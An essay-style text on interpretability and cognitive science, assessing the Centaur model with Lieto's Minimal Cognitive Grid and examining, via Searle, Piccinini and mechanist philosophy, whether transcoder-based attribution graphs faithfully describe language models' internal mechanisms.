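Suppose you take rocket A, which usually goes to the blue planet, but this time it takes you to the red one, where you find treasure. If *Q* for rocket A was 0.5 and *α* is 0.2, the first formula raises it to 0.6, and a model-free player will be more inclined to choose rocket A next time. A model-based player will want to get back to the red planet. If the red planet is now worth 0.8 and the blue one 0.3, the second formula gives rocket A 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.45 and rocket B 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65, so the model-based player switches to rocket B. Real people combine the two approaches, in proportions that vary widely from person to person.

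### The Minimal Cognitive Grid

Lieto proposed the Minimal Cognitive Grid in his 2021 book to place models on the scale between functional and structural. He adapted it from a list of seven criteria by the roboticist Barbara Webb. Donvito and Lieto (2026) later gave it formulas in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, which Da Pelo and colleagues apply to Centaur. The grid has three dimensions.

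The functional/structural ratio depends on a list of constraints, which the evaluators take from psychological theories of the task. Each constraint *i* has a weight *wᵢ*, and the weights add up to 1. The model gets a score *sᵢ* of 1 if it implements the mechanism that the theory describes, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

*S* = Σ *wᵢsᵢ*

*FSR* = (1 − *S*) / (*S* + 0.01)

The 0.01 is there to prevent division by zero. A ratio above 1 puts the model on the functional side. To get a number between 0 and 1 that rises with structural similarity, the evaluators convert the ratio into an index, which works out as

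*FSR′* = 1 / (1 + *FSR*)

Donvito and Lieto acknowledge that this brings us back almost exactly to *S*. Da Pelo and colleagues use four constraints for the two-step task, and Centaur meets one of them.

| Constraint | Weight | Centaur's score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from each outcome as it happens | 1/3 | 0 | Its weights stay fixed during the task |
| Evaluates rockets through the transition structure | 1/3 | 0 | It has no explicit representation of *T* |
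| Has a limited working memory | 1/6 | 0 | It can draw on far more than the three or four items that people can hold |
| Keeps information until the outcome | 1/6 | 1 | It can look back at the whole session in its prompt |

This makes *S* one sixth, or 0.17. The raw ratio is 0.83 divided by 0.177, which is 4.72, and the index is 0.17 again.

Generality, the second dimension, measures how wide a range of abilities the model covers. It can score 0, 0.5 or 1 in each of four cognitive domains and in a fifth domain for the senses and movement, which counts for as much as the other four together:

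*G* = 0.5 × (average of the four cognitive scores) + 0.5 × (sensorimotor score)

Centaur gets 1 for quantitative knowledge, fluid reasoning and language, and 0 for vision. It also gets 0 for the fifth domain because it has no body. *G* is half of 0.75, which Da Pelo and colleagues give as 0.37.

The third dimension, performance match, compares the model's results, errors and response times with those of people:

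*PM* = *αA* + *βE* + *γT*

The three weights add up to 1 (*α* and *T* have different meanings here than in the learning formulas). For accuracy, *A* = 1 / (1 + |Δ|), where Δ is the average difference between the model's score and the human one. *E* is the share of benchmarks on which the model makes human-like errors. *T* is the average of 1 / (1 + *d*), where *d* is the model's proportional deviation from the human response time.

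The two-step task has no right answers, so Da Pelo and colleagues measure accuracy by how well Centaur predicts human choices. A model's penalty for each choice is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the option the person chose. Centaur's average penalty is 0.51, equivalent to giving the actual choice a probability of about 60%. Their stand-in for a human baseline is a standard psychological model of the task, which averages 0.58 on people whose data were not used to fit it. The difference is 0.07, so *A* is 0.93. Centaur's simulated players also show the human spread from model-free to model-based, so it scores 1 for errors.

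Da Pelo and colleagues leave out response times. Binz and colleagues found that people take longer over choices about which Centaur is less certain, and that this uncertainty accounts for 87% of the variance in response times. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that Centaur's uncertainty just redescribes its predictions of human choices, and that the time it takes to run depends on the hardware. With accuracy and errors each given half the weight, *PM* is 0.96.

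The combined score gives the structural index twice the weight of either of the others:

*P* = 0.5 × *FSR′* + 0.25 × *G* + 0.25 × *PM*

For Centaur, that is 0.5 × 0.17 + 0.25 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.96, or 0.42. Da Pelo and colleagues conclude that Centaur is an excellent emulator of behaviour but a poor model of how people decide.

The accuracy formula is too lenient to tell us much. Someone who predicted every choice by tossing a coin would have an average penalty of log 2, or about 0.69, and the formula would give them an *A* of about 0.90, hardly less than Centaur's. Only the score for errors clearly separates the two. The formula also lowers Centaur's score for predicting people better than the psychological model does, because it penalises distance from the baseline in either direction.

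### Can other models do what Centaur does?

Centaur's success at predicting people would be weaker evidence about cognition if many systems that nobody regards as models of the mind could predict people equally well. Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show that such systems can, using five general-purpose language models. They gave the models access to a document describing the reward scheme of the two-step task through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant material and adds it to the prompt. They didn't train the models on human choices.

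| System | Average penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 |
| Llama 4 Maverick with retrieval | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o with retrieval | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.1 with retrieval | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with retrieval | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with retrieval | 0.58 |
| Psychological model | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 without the extra training | 0.63 |

The psychological model does worse here than in the grid because Binz and colleagues fitted it to the rocket version and tested it on a version with magic carpets. Four of the five models did significantly worse than Centaur. The difference for Llama 4 Maverick was not significant (*p* = 0.095), but this doesn't show that it is as good as Centaur.

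The numbers are also hard to compare. Centaur's penalty comes directly from the probabilities it assigns to the options. For the other models, Da Pelo and colleagues had to estimate these probabilities by asking for each decision 150 times and counting the answers that matched the human choice. They did this at temperature 0, where a model is supposed to give its most likely answer every time. The estimates therefore rely on hosted models being slightly inconsistent even at that setting, and this variation may have little to do with the probabilities the models assign.

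A bigger problem is that the document listed which aliens would hand over treasure in each round, which human players don't know when they choose. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed the information for the current round, the average penalty rose to 0.669 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.688 for GPT-5.1, close to a coin flip's 0.693. So the experiment doesn't show that ordinary language models can predict people as well as Centaur from the same information. It does support the argument about mechanisms in a way, because the models came close to human choices by looking up something no human player could have seen.

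Da Pelo and colleagues also asked three of the models to predict, with each choice, how active 14 brain regions would be. They compared the answers with scans of people doing the task. The average correlation was 0.93 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.92 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.86 for GPT-5.1, although the models got the absolute levels of activity wrong. Binz and colleagues had reported a peak of about 0.37 for Centaur, but their test was much harder because they trained a decoder to predict brain activity from Centaur's internal activations, one region at a time. Da Pelo and colleagues checked only whether the models' answers had the right pattern across regions.

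The instructions also included an example of such a profile. If some regions are always more active than others during this task, a program that copied the example every time might score nearly as high. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the agreement. Their result is a good reason to distrust high correlations across brain regions in general, but it is little evidence about Centaur's activations, which they did not examine.

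### How much depends on one zero

The case against Centaur as an explanation of human choices therefore rests mostly on its structural score. Da Pelo and colleagues checked whether the scores depended on their choice of weights by raising and lowering each weight by 30%. The structural index stayed between 0.13 and 0.22 and the combined score between 0.32 and 0.51, but they didn't vary the zeros and ones.

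They give Centaur a zero for evaluating rockets through the transition structure because it chooses in a single forward pass (one run through its layers) and has no explicit representation of *T*. Centaur often behaves like a model-based player, but they count this as functional only. They inferred the zero from the architecture, and nobody had traced the circuits that produce this behaviour. The architecture doesn't settle the matter. Claude also answers the spider prompt in a single forward pass, and the "ant" swap showed that this pass contains an intermediate step. Claude 3.5 Haiku also does addition with a circuit that nobody designed.

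Researchers could look for the missing mechanism in much the same way. They would need to find activations that stand for where each rocket usually goes, and others that stand for what each planet is worth. Then they could swap the rockets' usual destinations inside the network and see whether Centaur changed its choice as the formula predicts. Suppose that it did. Da Pelo and colleagues don't calculate this case, but their own formulas give:

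*S* = 1/6 + 1/3 = 0.50

*FSR* = 0.50 / 0.51 = 0.98

*P* = 0.5 × 0.505 + 0.25 × 0.375 + 0.25 × 0.967 ≈ 0.59

One positive finding would raise the combined score more than any of the changes in the weights did. It would put Centaur just on the structural side of the line, though only because of the 0.01 in the formula, without which the ratio would be exactly 1. There is no evidence so far that Centaur contains such a mechanism, but the low score is based on an assumption about its internals and presented as a finding.

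The zero for learning is open to question too. Da Pelo and colleagues say that this constraint concerns a model's parameters, and Centaur's don't change during the task. But the five parameters of the psychological model they use as the baseline, including its learning rate, also stay fixed while it predicts new participants' choices. That model's estimate of how good each option is changes from round to round. A language model could keep such estimates in its activations, which change as the record of the session in its prompt grows. If researchers found those estimates as well, and counted them, *S* would be 0.83 and the combined score about 0.75.

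Scoring each constraint as 0 or 1 makes these jumps larger than they need to be. In 2022, Lieto had presented the grid as an alternative to yes-or-no answers, with all three dimensions allowing degrees. Donvito and Lieto defend the binary scores by saying they want to know whether a mechanism is present. That question makes sense for a hand-written program like Newell and Simon's. But a trained network may use the transition structure in some rounds and a shortcut in others, or use both at once and add the results.

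Centaur's combined score also depends heavily on how the evaluators divide up the constraints. They split memory into two halves, and Centaur passed one. If they had treated memory as a single constraint, the score would have been about 0.51 if Centaur had passed it or 0.34 if it had failed.

The constraints come from a theory of how people do the task, so the grid can only be as good as that theory. For analogies and metaphors, Donvito and Lieto drew their constraints from two competing theories, because they thought it would be inconsistent to judge every program by just one. Da Pelo and colleagues rely on the standard account of the two-step task, in which people combine model-free and model-based learning. By that account, some people are almost purely model-free, and they would get a zero for the transition structure, just like Centaur. Centaur also predicts human choices better than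 the psychological model does, so the standard account may miss something about those choices.

Da Pelo and colleagues sometimes write as if the grid also showed whether a system has cognitive abilities of its own. They conclude, for instance, that Centaur's success isn't enough to credit it with cognition. But a low score is only evidence that Centaur doesn't work as people do. Searle's Martians might also get a low score, and they would still think. Lieto says in his Turin slides that functional AI could be a way of exploring "possible minds", which have our capacities but exercise them differently. A high score wouldn't show that a system has a mind, either. Da Pelo and colleagues say this in a footnote about structural similarity, and Lieto's version of weak AI requires it.

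The grid assesses whether Centaur resembles people because its target is the human mind. Someone who wants to explain Centaur itself would find it useful to know that the network multiplies the chance of reaching each planet by the planet's value, even if no person ever does this.

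## Stating what an interpretability claim explains

Suppose researchers did look inside Centaur and found that it multiplies the chance of reaching each planet by what the planet is worth. They could report this in at least three ways:

- Centaur chooses rockets the way people do.
- Centaur chooses rockets by multiplying those two numbers.
- Centaur believes that rocket A usually flies to the blue planet.

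All three could pass as claims about "the model" because the word has several uses here. Centaur is a language model, its creators offer it as a model of human cognition, and a diagram of its circuits would be a model of Centaur. So the first step is to identify a claim's target (what the researchers want to explain), its account (what they explain it with), and the relation they claim between the two.

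In the claim that Centaur chooses as people do, people are the target and Centaur is the account. In the claim that Centaur multiplies, Centaur is the target, and the account is whatever circuit or replacement model the researchers have made of it. The claim about belief attributes a mental state to Centaur. It doesn't relate an account to a target, and someone could make it without knowing how Centaur works.

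The imagined discovery would support only the claim about multiplication. Researchers would also need evidence about people to show that people choose the same way, and a theory of which internal states count as beliefs to show that Centaur believes anything.

Searle and Lieto were mainly concerned with whether programs explain people and have minds. Strong AI, as Searle defines it, is the view that they do both, while Lieto wants programs that explain people without having minds. Neither was trying to find out how a program works, whereas interpretability researchers have to discover circuits that nobody wrote.

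*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field as producing explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. Roughly, this means that they are about the network itself, refer to things that are really in it, trace causes step by step, and could be shown to be wrong by experiments. A claim can have all four properties without implying anything about human psychology or literal mental states.

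### Storms, calculators and rocks

Meteorologists can simulate a storm by dividing the air over a region into boxes and having a program calculate the pressure and wind in each box, minute by minute, although the storm itself doesn't compute anything. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini would call this computational modelling. His *Computational Modelling vs. Computational Explanation* (2007) distinguishes it from computational explanation, which explains what a system does by the computations the system itself performs.

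Piccinini therefore needs a way to tell which systems compute. In *Computing Mechanisms* (2007), he describes a computing mechanism as one whose function is to produce strings of digits from other strings of digits (and possibly from its own internal states), by a rule that applies to all the relevant inputs and depends on which digits went in and in what order. A digit here can be any physical state that the parts of the machine reliably distinguish, such as a voltage close to a set value. Calculators and digital computers clearly compute, while planetary systems, the weather and digestion clearly don't, although Searle had said that digestion could be described as information processing.

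A chip that runs Claude produces strings of digits from other strings by fixed rules, so it clearly computes. When researchers write that Claude identifies an animal and then retrieves its number of legs, they mean that Claude itself carries out those steps, and they can be right. An account of a storm can't be right in this way, because when a weather program multiplies two numbers, each number may correspond to something in the air, but nothing in the air multiplies them.

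This also affects how Searle's distinction between simulation and duplication applies. Unlike a simulated storm, which gets no one wet, a simulated calculator gives real sums. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations of networks to be detailed enough to run as programs. A program built from a correct explanation would really perform the computation that researchers had found in Claude. It would also reason if reasoning is only computation, which Searle denied.

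We already know that Claude computes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers know essentially everything about the network at the level of matrix multiplications. Researchers want to know which computation those multiplications implement, and Searle came to think that questions of this kind have no objective answer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* illustrates the problem with a rock that warms in the morning sun from temperature *T* to *T* + 1, *T* + 2 and *T* + 3. If we label *T* and *T* + 2 as "0", and *T* + 1 and *T* + 3 as "1", the rock goes through the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, like a simple device that flips its state at every step. If we are free to label states however we like, we can find almost any computation in almost any object. Searle and Hilary Putnam both concluded that calling the brain a computer is empty.

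Piccinini instead thinks Searle and Putnam must have started from too loose an idea of computing, because computer scientists and neuroscientists settle disagreements about what a system computes by collecting evidence about the system. Other philosophers have tried to say what the idea lacked. One objection is that the labels fit what the rock did that morning but not what it would have done in other conditions. If the rock is at *T* in the evening, it won't warm up to *T* + 1, whereas the flipping device goes from 0 to 1 at any time of day. Jack Copeland also objects that whoever labelled the rock chose the computation first and made the labels fit it afterwards.

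Interpretability researchers could make the same mistake. Someone who looks at Claude's activations on a few prompts and labels them "webs", "spider" and "eight" may have found a pattern that fits only those prompts. The "ant" swap is good evidence against this, because it put Claude into a state the prompt would not have produced, and the answer still changed as the two-hop account predicted.

Piccinini also separates computing from representing. A machine can put strings of letters into alphabetical order whether or not the letters stand for anything. Many philosophers of mind disagree and follow Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation". But if Piccinini is right, researchers could describe Claude's algorithm correctly and still be wrong to say that one of its states represents spiders.

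In *How Computation Explains*, Richmond (2022) questions whether so much should depend on what counts as a computer. He holds that computational explanations of the brain are valuable for the concepts and strategies they bring to its study. His point matters more for brains than for language models, since almost nobody doubts that a chip computes.

### What makes an explanation mechanistic

A question like "Why does Claude answer 8?" can be about Claude's history or about its workings. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes explanations that cite earlier causes from constitutive explanations, which describe a system's working parts. The many texts about spiders in Claude's training data may explain why it has a "spider" pattern. A circuit is a constitutive explanation because it shows what the pattern does when Claude answers the question.

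Philosophers have worked out, mainly by studying biology, what such an explanation needs. *Thinking about mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) analysed mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes. In the greenhouse effect, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), the entities include the sun, the Earth and the gases in the atmosphere, and the activities are emitting and absorbing radiation. The organisation matters too, since the gases trap heat only because they surround the Earth.

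In the spider circuit, the entities are features, and their activities are raising or lowering the strength of other features and the scores of possible answers. The organisation is the pattern of connections between them, including which features are in earlier layers. What belongs in the mechanism depends on what it is supposed to explain. A feature for English text may be active throughout the spider prompt, but it belongs in the mechanism for answering "8" only if that answer depends on it.

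Some apparent explanations only restate the thing to be explained. Saying that a powder causes hallucinations because it has hallucinogenic powers doesn't explain how the powder works. "Claude answers two-hop questions correctly because it can reason" has the same problem unless the speaker can say what the reasoning consists of. Philosophers call a model purely phenomenal if it describes a mechanism's inputs and outputs, and what modifies them, but leaves out the relevant causes inside. Even a formula that predicted all of Claude's answers would be a purely phenomenal model.

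Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, proposed a requirement that rules out such models. The variables in an explanatory model must correspond to parts, activities, properties or organisational features of the target mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations between the parts. The requirement was meant for neuroscience, but it is easy to apply to the made-up graph for the spider prompt.

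| In the account | What has to be true of the network |
|---|---|
| The "spider" node | Some pattern of activity goes with spiders, on this prompt and similar ones |
| The arrow from "spins webs" to "spider" | Changing the "spins webs" pattern changes the strength of the "spider" pattern |
| The arrow from "spider" to "8" | Changing the "spider" pattern changes the score for "8" |
| The absence of an arrow from "spins webs" to "8" | If researchers hold the "spider" pattern fixed, changing "spins webs" has little effect on "8" |

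The last row separates the two-hop account from a mixture of two hops and a shortcut, but people tend to overlook it. The "ant" swap tests the arrow from "spider" to "8". It also limits how strong a shortcut could be, because the model answered "6" even though the prompt still mentioned webs. A weak shortcut could still exist alongside the two hops, and a graph that omitted it would be slightly wrong about the network.

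Kaplan and Craver require only that an explanation of how a mechanism works convey some information about what is inside it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses. They don't require a model to include every detail, and they don't claim that more detail always makes an explanation better. Researchers can therefore prune an attribution graph or combine similar features, as long as what remains corresponds to something in the network.

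Not everyone accepts that explanations need this kind of correspondence. Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, analyses a mathematical model that she thinks explains something about neurons in a way that Kaplan and Craver's account can't accommodate. Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, argues that psychologists' models are not, in general, models of mechanisms. These are good reasons not to dismiss every explanation that doesn't identify parts. For example, someone might explain a network's mistakes by a general fact about its training, without identifying any features. But researchers who publish a circuit are describing parts and causes, so it is fair to ask whether the network has them.

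It is less clear how finely researchers should divide the network into parts. Depending on its settings, a method for extracting features may find one feature for spiders or a separate one for each of several kinds of spider. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a problem only for those who assume that each network has a single correct decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without calling any one of these the real mechanism, and the best choice depends on what they want to predict or control. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, argue that a network has a unique ideal explanation in terms of the structures it has learned.

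If Williams and colleagues are right, two research teams could publish different graphs of the same answer and both be correct. Each team still has to show that changing the parts of its graph has the effects the graph predicts. It also has to say what those parts are, since an experiment on a broad "spider" group of features may reveal little about any one feature in it.

### Taking out the mental verb

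With the target and the account settled, it becomes possible to separate what a mental verb says about causes from whatever else it suggests. One can do this for almost any sentence about a network:

1. Write down which network the sentence is about, and on what kind of prompt.
2. Replace the mental verb with a causal claim that names an internal state, what produces it, and how the output would change if it were different.
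3. Write down what the verb suggested that the causal claim leaves out.
4. If an experiment on the network could test any of this remainder, move that part into the causal claim.
5. Say what result would refute each part.

None of the three sentences below comes from a real paper.

Someone tells a language model that they have run out of eggs and asks for a cake recipe, and the model gives one without eggs. A researcher might explain this by saying that the network represents that the cook has no eggs. The causal claim is that requests like this produce a certain pattern of activity, and that the pattern causes the network to leave eggs out of the recipe. If the pattern is just as strong when the cook has a dozen eggs, the claim is false, and the pattern probably correlates with the topic of eggs. If researchers remove the pattern and the recipe still has no eggs, then the recipe doesn't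 depend on the pattern, or at least not on the pattern alone.

The rest of the claim is that the pattern is about the missing eggs, as the cook's own belief is. Williams and colleagues would call the pattern the vehicle and the lack of eggs its content, and they complain that researchers use the word "feature" for both. The experiments show that the vehicle exists and has effects. How far they also establish its content depends on one's theory of what makes a state about something. If content depends only on what causes a state and what the network uses it for, the experiments may provide most of the evidence we need. Searle would say that they do not help settle whether the pattern is about the eggs.

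*The network plans its route before it gives the first direction.* A visitor asks how to walk from the station to a museum across the river. Turning left outside the station leads to a bridge, and turning right leads to a tunnel. The network's answer starts with "left". The causal claim is that a state representing the bridge is present before the network outputs "left" and causes that output. If so, replacing that state with one representing the tunnel should make the answer start with "right".

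The claim is false if the state for the bridge appears only after "left". It is also doubtful if the state appears before "left" but the swap doesn't change the first direction, even though the same swap changes later ones. The network may then have started with "left" simply because most directions from that station do.

The remaining claims are that the network compared possible routes and that it wanted to get the visitor to the museum. An experiment can test whether it compared routes, so that part belongs in the causal claim. If it did, there should be states for both crossings before the first direction, and weakening the state for the bridge should make the network choose the tunnel. The experiment might instead show that a state for the bridge guides the directions and that there is no state for the tunnel. The first causal claim would still hold, but many people would hesitate to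 call this planning. The claim about wanting stays outside the causal claim unless someone can say what state in the network would count as wanting.

"The network understands percentages" is harder to rewrite, because "understands" doesn't refer to any particular state or output. The writer has to choose a causal claim, such as that the network uses the same internal steps for discounts, taxes and pay rises. If so, then for a full price of $200, changing the state for 20% to one for 30% should lower the discounted price from $160 to $140 and raise the price with tax from $240 to $260. Even if the network gets every answer right, the claim is false if the network has a separate circuit for each kind of problem, so that changing the steps for discounts has no effect on taxes.

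Someone could reasonably reply that understanding percentages never required shared steps, but they should then propose another causal claim before they see the results. Otherwise they can too easily keep saying that the model understands percentages, whatever the results are. In 2023, for example, Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft reported that a conversation with GPT-4 showed "profound understanding" of undergraduate mathematics. GPT-4 had made a mistake in one formula, but they judged from the rest of the conversation that this wasn't due to a lack of understanding. They may have been right, since people who understand mathematics make slips too. But if correct answers count as evidence of understanding, we need to know which mistakes would count against it.

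Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, has a different objection to their method, which looked only at inputs and outputs. When a child passes a psychological test, we infer that the child is thinking, partly because we know that children's brains resemble those of adults. We have similar background knowledge about crows, from evolutionary biology and studies of their brains. We have no such knowledge about GPT-4, which also learned from far more text than any person could read. Grzankowski concludes that researchers must look inside the system, because whether it understands depends on how it produces its answers. He admits he has no full account of what intelligence requires.

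If the network uses the same steps for discounts, taxes and pay rises, Grzankowski could count this as some evidence that it literally understands percentages. Searle would count it as no evidence, because he could follow the same steps by hand without knowing what they were for. They could disagree about this even if they agreed on every experimental result, so anyone who means "understands" literally has to defend a theory of understanding as well as their account of the circuit.

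## Checking whether the account copies the network's mechanism or only its output

Searle distinguished simulating a mind from duplicating one, and a similar distinction applies to interpretability tools. An attribution graph is built from a readable replacement model, which may give the same outputs as the network but compute them by different steps. The graph would then describe the replacement's steps rather than the network's.

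The gap between a network and its replacement can be closed, because both are computations and one could in principle go through exactly the same steps as the other. Searle's gap is different, because he thought that brains have powers no program could supply. Researchers call an account faithful if it matches the steps by which the network gets its output. In Lieto's terms, a replacement that matches only the outputs is a functional model of the network, just as a jet is a functional model of a bird. Anyone who publishes a circuit is offering a structural model.

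Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, compare replacement models to the model organisms of biology. Someone who tests a drug on mice learns about mice first, and about people only if the two are alike in the relevant ways. Šekrst and Geld point out that people often question this assumption of similarity but seldom test it.

### Training a replacement

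The readable part of the replacement is a transcoder. It takes the same input as an MLP block and learns to predict the block's output, but it uses features instead of neurons, and only a few of them are active at a time. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If *h′*(*k*) is the input to the MLP block in layer *k*, the activations of that layer's features are

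*a*(*k*) = JumpReLU(*E*(*k*) × *h′*(*k*))

where *E*(*k*) is a matrix of learned weights and JumpReLU sets every number below a threshold to zero. To predict the MLP output in layer *m*, the transcoder adds up what the features in layers 1 to *m* write there:

*ŷ*(*m*) = *D*(1, *m*) × *a*(1) + … + *D*(*m*, *m*) × *a*(*m*)

Each *D* is another matrix of learned weights. Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss as small as possible:

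loss = Σ |*ŷ*(*m*) − *y*(*m*)|² + *λ* Σ tanh(*c* × |*Dᵢ*| × *aᵢ*)

The first sum runs over the layers and measures how far the predictions are from the real MLP outputs, *y*. The second sum runs over the features and penalizes their use, with the constants *λ* and *c* setting the penalty's size and shape. |*Dᵢ*| is the norm of the vector formed by concatenating everything that feature *i* writes to any layer. Since tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the best way to reduce the penalty is to use fewer features.

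This loss does not depend on how the network's own neurons compute *y* from *h′*. A different computation that produces the same outputs scores just as well, or better if it needs fewer features.

The whole replacement model substitutes the transcoder's predictions for every MLP output and leaves the attention blocks unchanged. Errors build up because those in early layers change the input to later ones. For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore use a local replacement model. They run the original network first, hold its attention proportions fixed, and add to each prediction whatever the transcoder missed. If one number in the real output was 10 and the features supply 8, an error node supplies the other 2. Barez and colleagues note that the local replacement can then match the network's activations on that prompt exactly. But it would match them however inaccurate the transcoder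 was, because the error nodes make up any difference.

An error node has arrows going out but none coming in, so the graph doesn't show what caused it. When Ameisen and colleagues asked a model for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal had come from.

Holding attention fixed also means the graph doesn't explain why the network attended to one token rather than another. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this "Sally" to the earlier one but doesn't show why the network attended to it. The reason is presumably that the earlier "Sally" also followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer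 "B" to the letter B in the list of options but didn't show how the network had picked 1945. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring these graphs, now offers a version for the small model Qwen3-1.7B that includes readable attention components, developed by OpenMOSS.

### What the published figures measure

Ameisen and colleagues tested their method mainly on an 18-layer research network. Their largest transcoder for this network has 10 million features, and the full replacement model built with it picked the same next token as the network on 50% of test prompts. They excluded easy cases by testing only tokens that the network predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The transcoder's average reconstruction error was about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and its error was 21.7%.

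Another score for the graphs, the replacement score, is the share of the influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the words of the prompt rather than to error nodes. The completeness score is less strict, and measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from something other than errors. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer network completes with "telephone", the graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, which means that about two fifths of the influence on "telephone" began at error nodes. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for transcoders they trained on two smaller networks, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B.

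These scores are for graphs before pruning. On a prompt about an invented International Advanced Security Group, Ameisen and colleagues' default pruning left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70, while lighter pruning left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87. The published diagrams are smaller still, because researchers group features by hand and show only the part they find most interesting. Grouping is hard to avoid. When Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", no single feature was active on all of them. They chose not to measure how much of the behaviour their final diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but dull, such as features for "this is a math problem".

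Even a perfect score wouldn't establish that the account is faithful, because a transcoder that got every MLP output right by the wrong steps would produce no error nodes. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders further to bring the replacement model's outputs closer to the network's. The outputs did get closer, but the graphs' replacement scores didn't improve.

Researchers sometimes infer too much from matching outputs. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that the transcoder replacement for a network with 0.6 billion parameters agreed with it on 98.7% of tokens. The paper concludes from this that a poor transcoder doesn't explain why a certain type of circuit wasn't found in that network. But a transcoder could agree on nearly every token and still produce some of them without the circuit the network uses.

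### Intervening on the network

Because matching outputs are weak evidence of matching mechanisms, Ameisen and colleagues also intervened on the original network. One of their prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer network completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features for saying each initial in the right place, and these activate features for saying "DA" and then "DAG". They inhibited one group of features at a time by reversing the sign of its activations, then measured the effect on the other groups and the output. Inhibiting either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for saying "DA", as expected from the graph.

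Researchers can also swap features by inhibiting the active ones and adding others from a different prompt, as in the "ant" experiment. Šekrst and Geld point out that both kinds of test are partly independent of the replacement, because the original network produces the answer. A replacement that misrepresented the network would tend to predict effects that don't appear. They add that this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the features that researchers change are still the transcoder's.

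However, some of these tests can hardly fail. In the made-up spider graph, suppose "spins webs" has an activation of 2 and its arrow to "spider" has a weight of 1.5. The weight comes from multiplying what the first feature writes by what the second one reads. If researchers remove "spins webs", hold attention fixed as before and measure "spider" with the same transcoder, then "spider" falls by 2 × 1.5 = 3 because they have repeated the same multiplication. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that direct effects like this are "nearly forced to be confirmed", and that the result is guaranteed for some choices of layer. The real test is whether removing "spins webs" also lowers the score for "8" further on.

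Researchers also have a lot of freedom in how they run the test. In the acronym experiments, Ameisen and colleagues tried several ranges of layers for each group of features and used the one with the largest effect on the output. Reversing the feature for saying "A" as the second letter had only a minor effect, so they increased the strength to minus five times the original activation, which had a larger one. They report often needing negative multiples to change an output, and suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism. That may well be right, but the graph has weaker support if the network changes its answer only when a feature is set to a value it would never take in normal use than if setting the feature to zero is enough.

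Some intervention tests are harder to pass. For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has one path from "Michael Jordan" to basketball and another from "sport" to the names of sports in general. If the paths are separate, inhibiting one should lower the score for "basketball" without much affecting the other path, and this is roughly what happened. Such a test can show that the graph is missing an arrow, whereas most interventions only confirm arrows already in it.

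Ameisen and colleagues also checked their graphs more systematically. On 20 prompts, they removed every feature in turn and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph assigned to that feature. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph put all the effects in the right order. They then made the same changes in the local replacement and in the original network. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The differences grew over more layers, much more in size than in direction. The largest transcoders, which have the lowest reconstruction error, were if anything slightly less faithful by this measure. So a short stretch of a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain from the first word of the prompt to the answer.

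### A transcoder that memorised

In a language model, nobody knows the true mechanism in advance, so researchers can't tell directly whether a transcoder has found it. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, instead trained transcoders on a network simple enough to understand completely. It takes a list of numbers and replaces each with its absolute value, so that 0.5 and −0.5 both become 0.5. Two neurons for each position are enough:

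|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. When Olah trained a transcoder on random lists, it learned almost exactly the network's ReLU neurons. Olah then made one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that recognised this whole list and reproduced it, although the network has no such mechanism.

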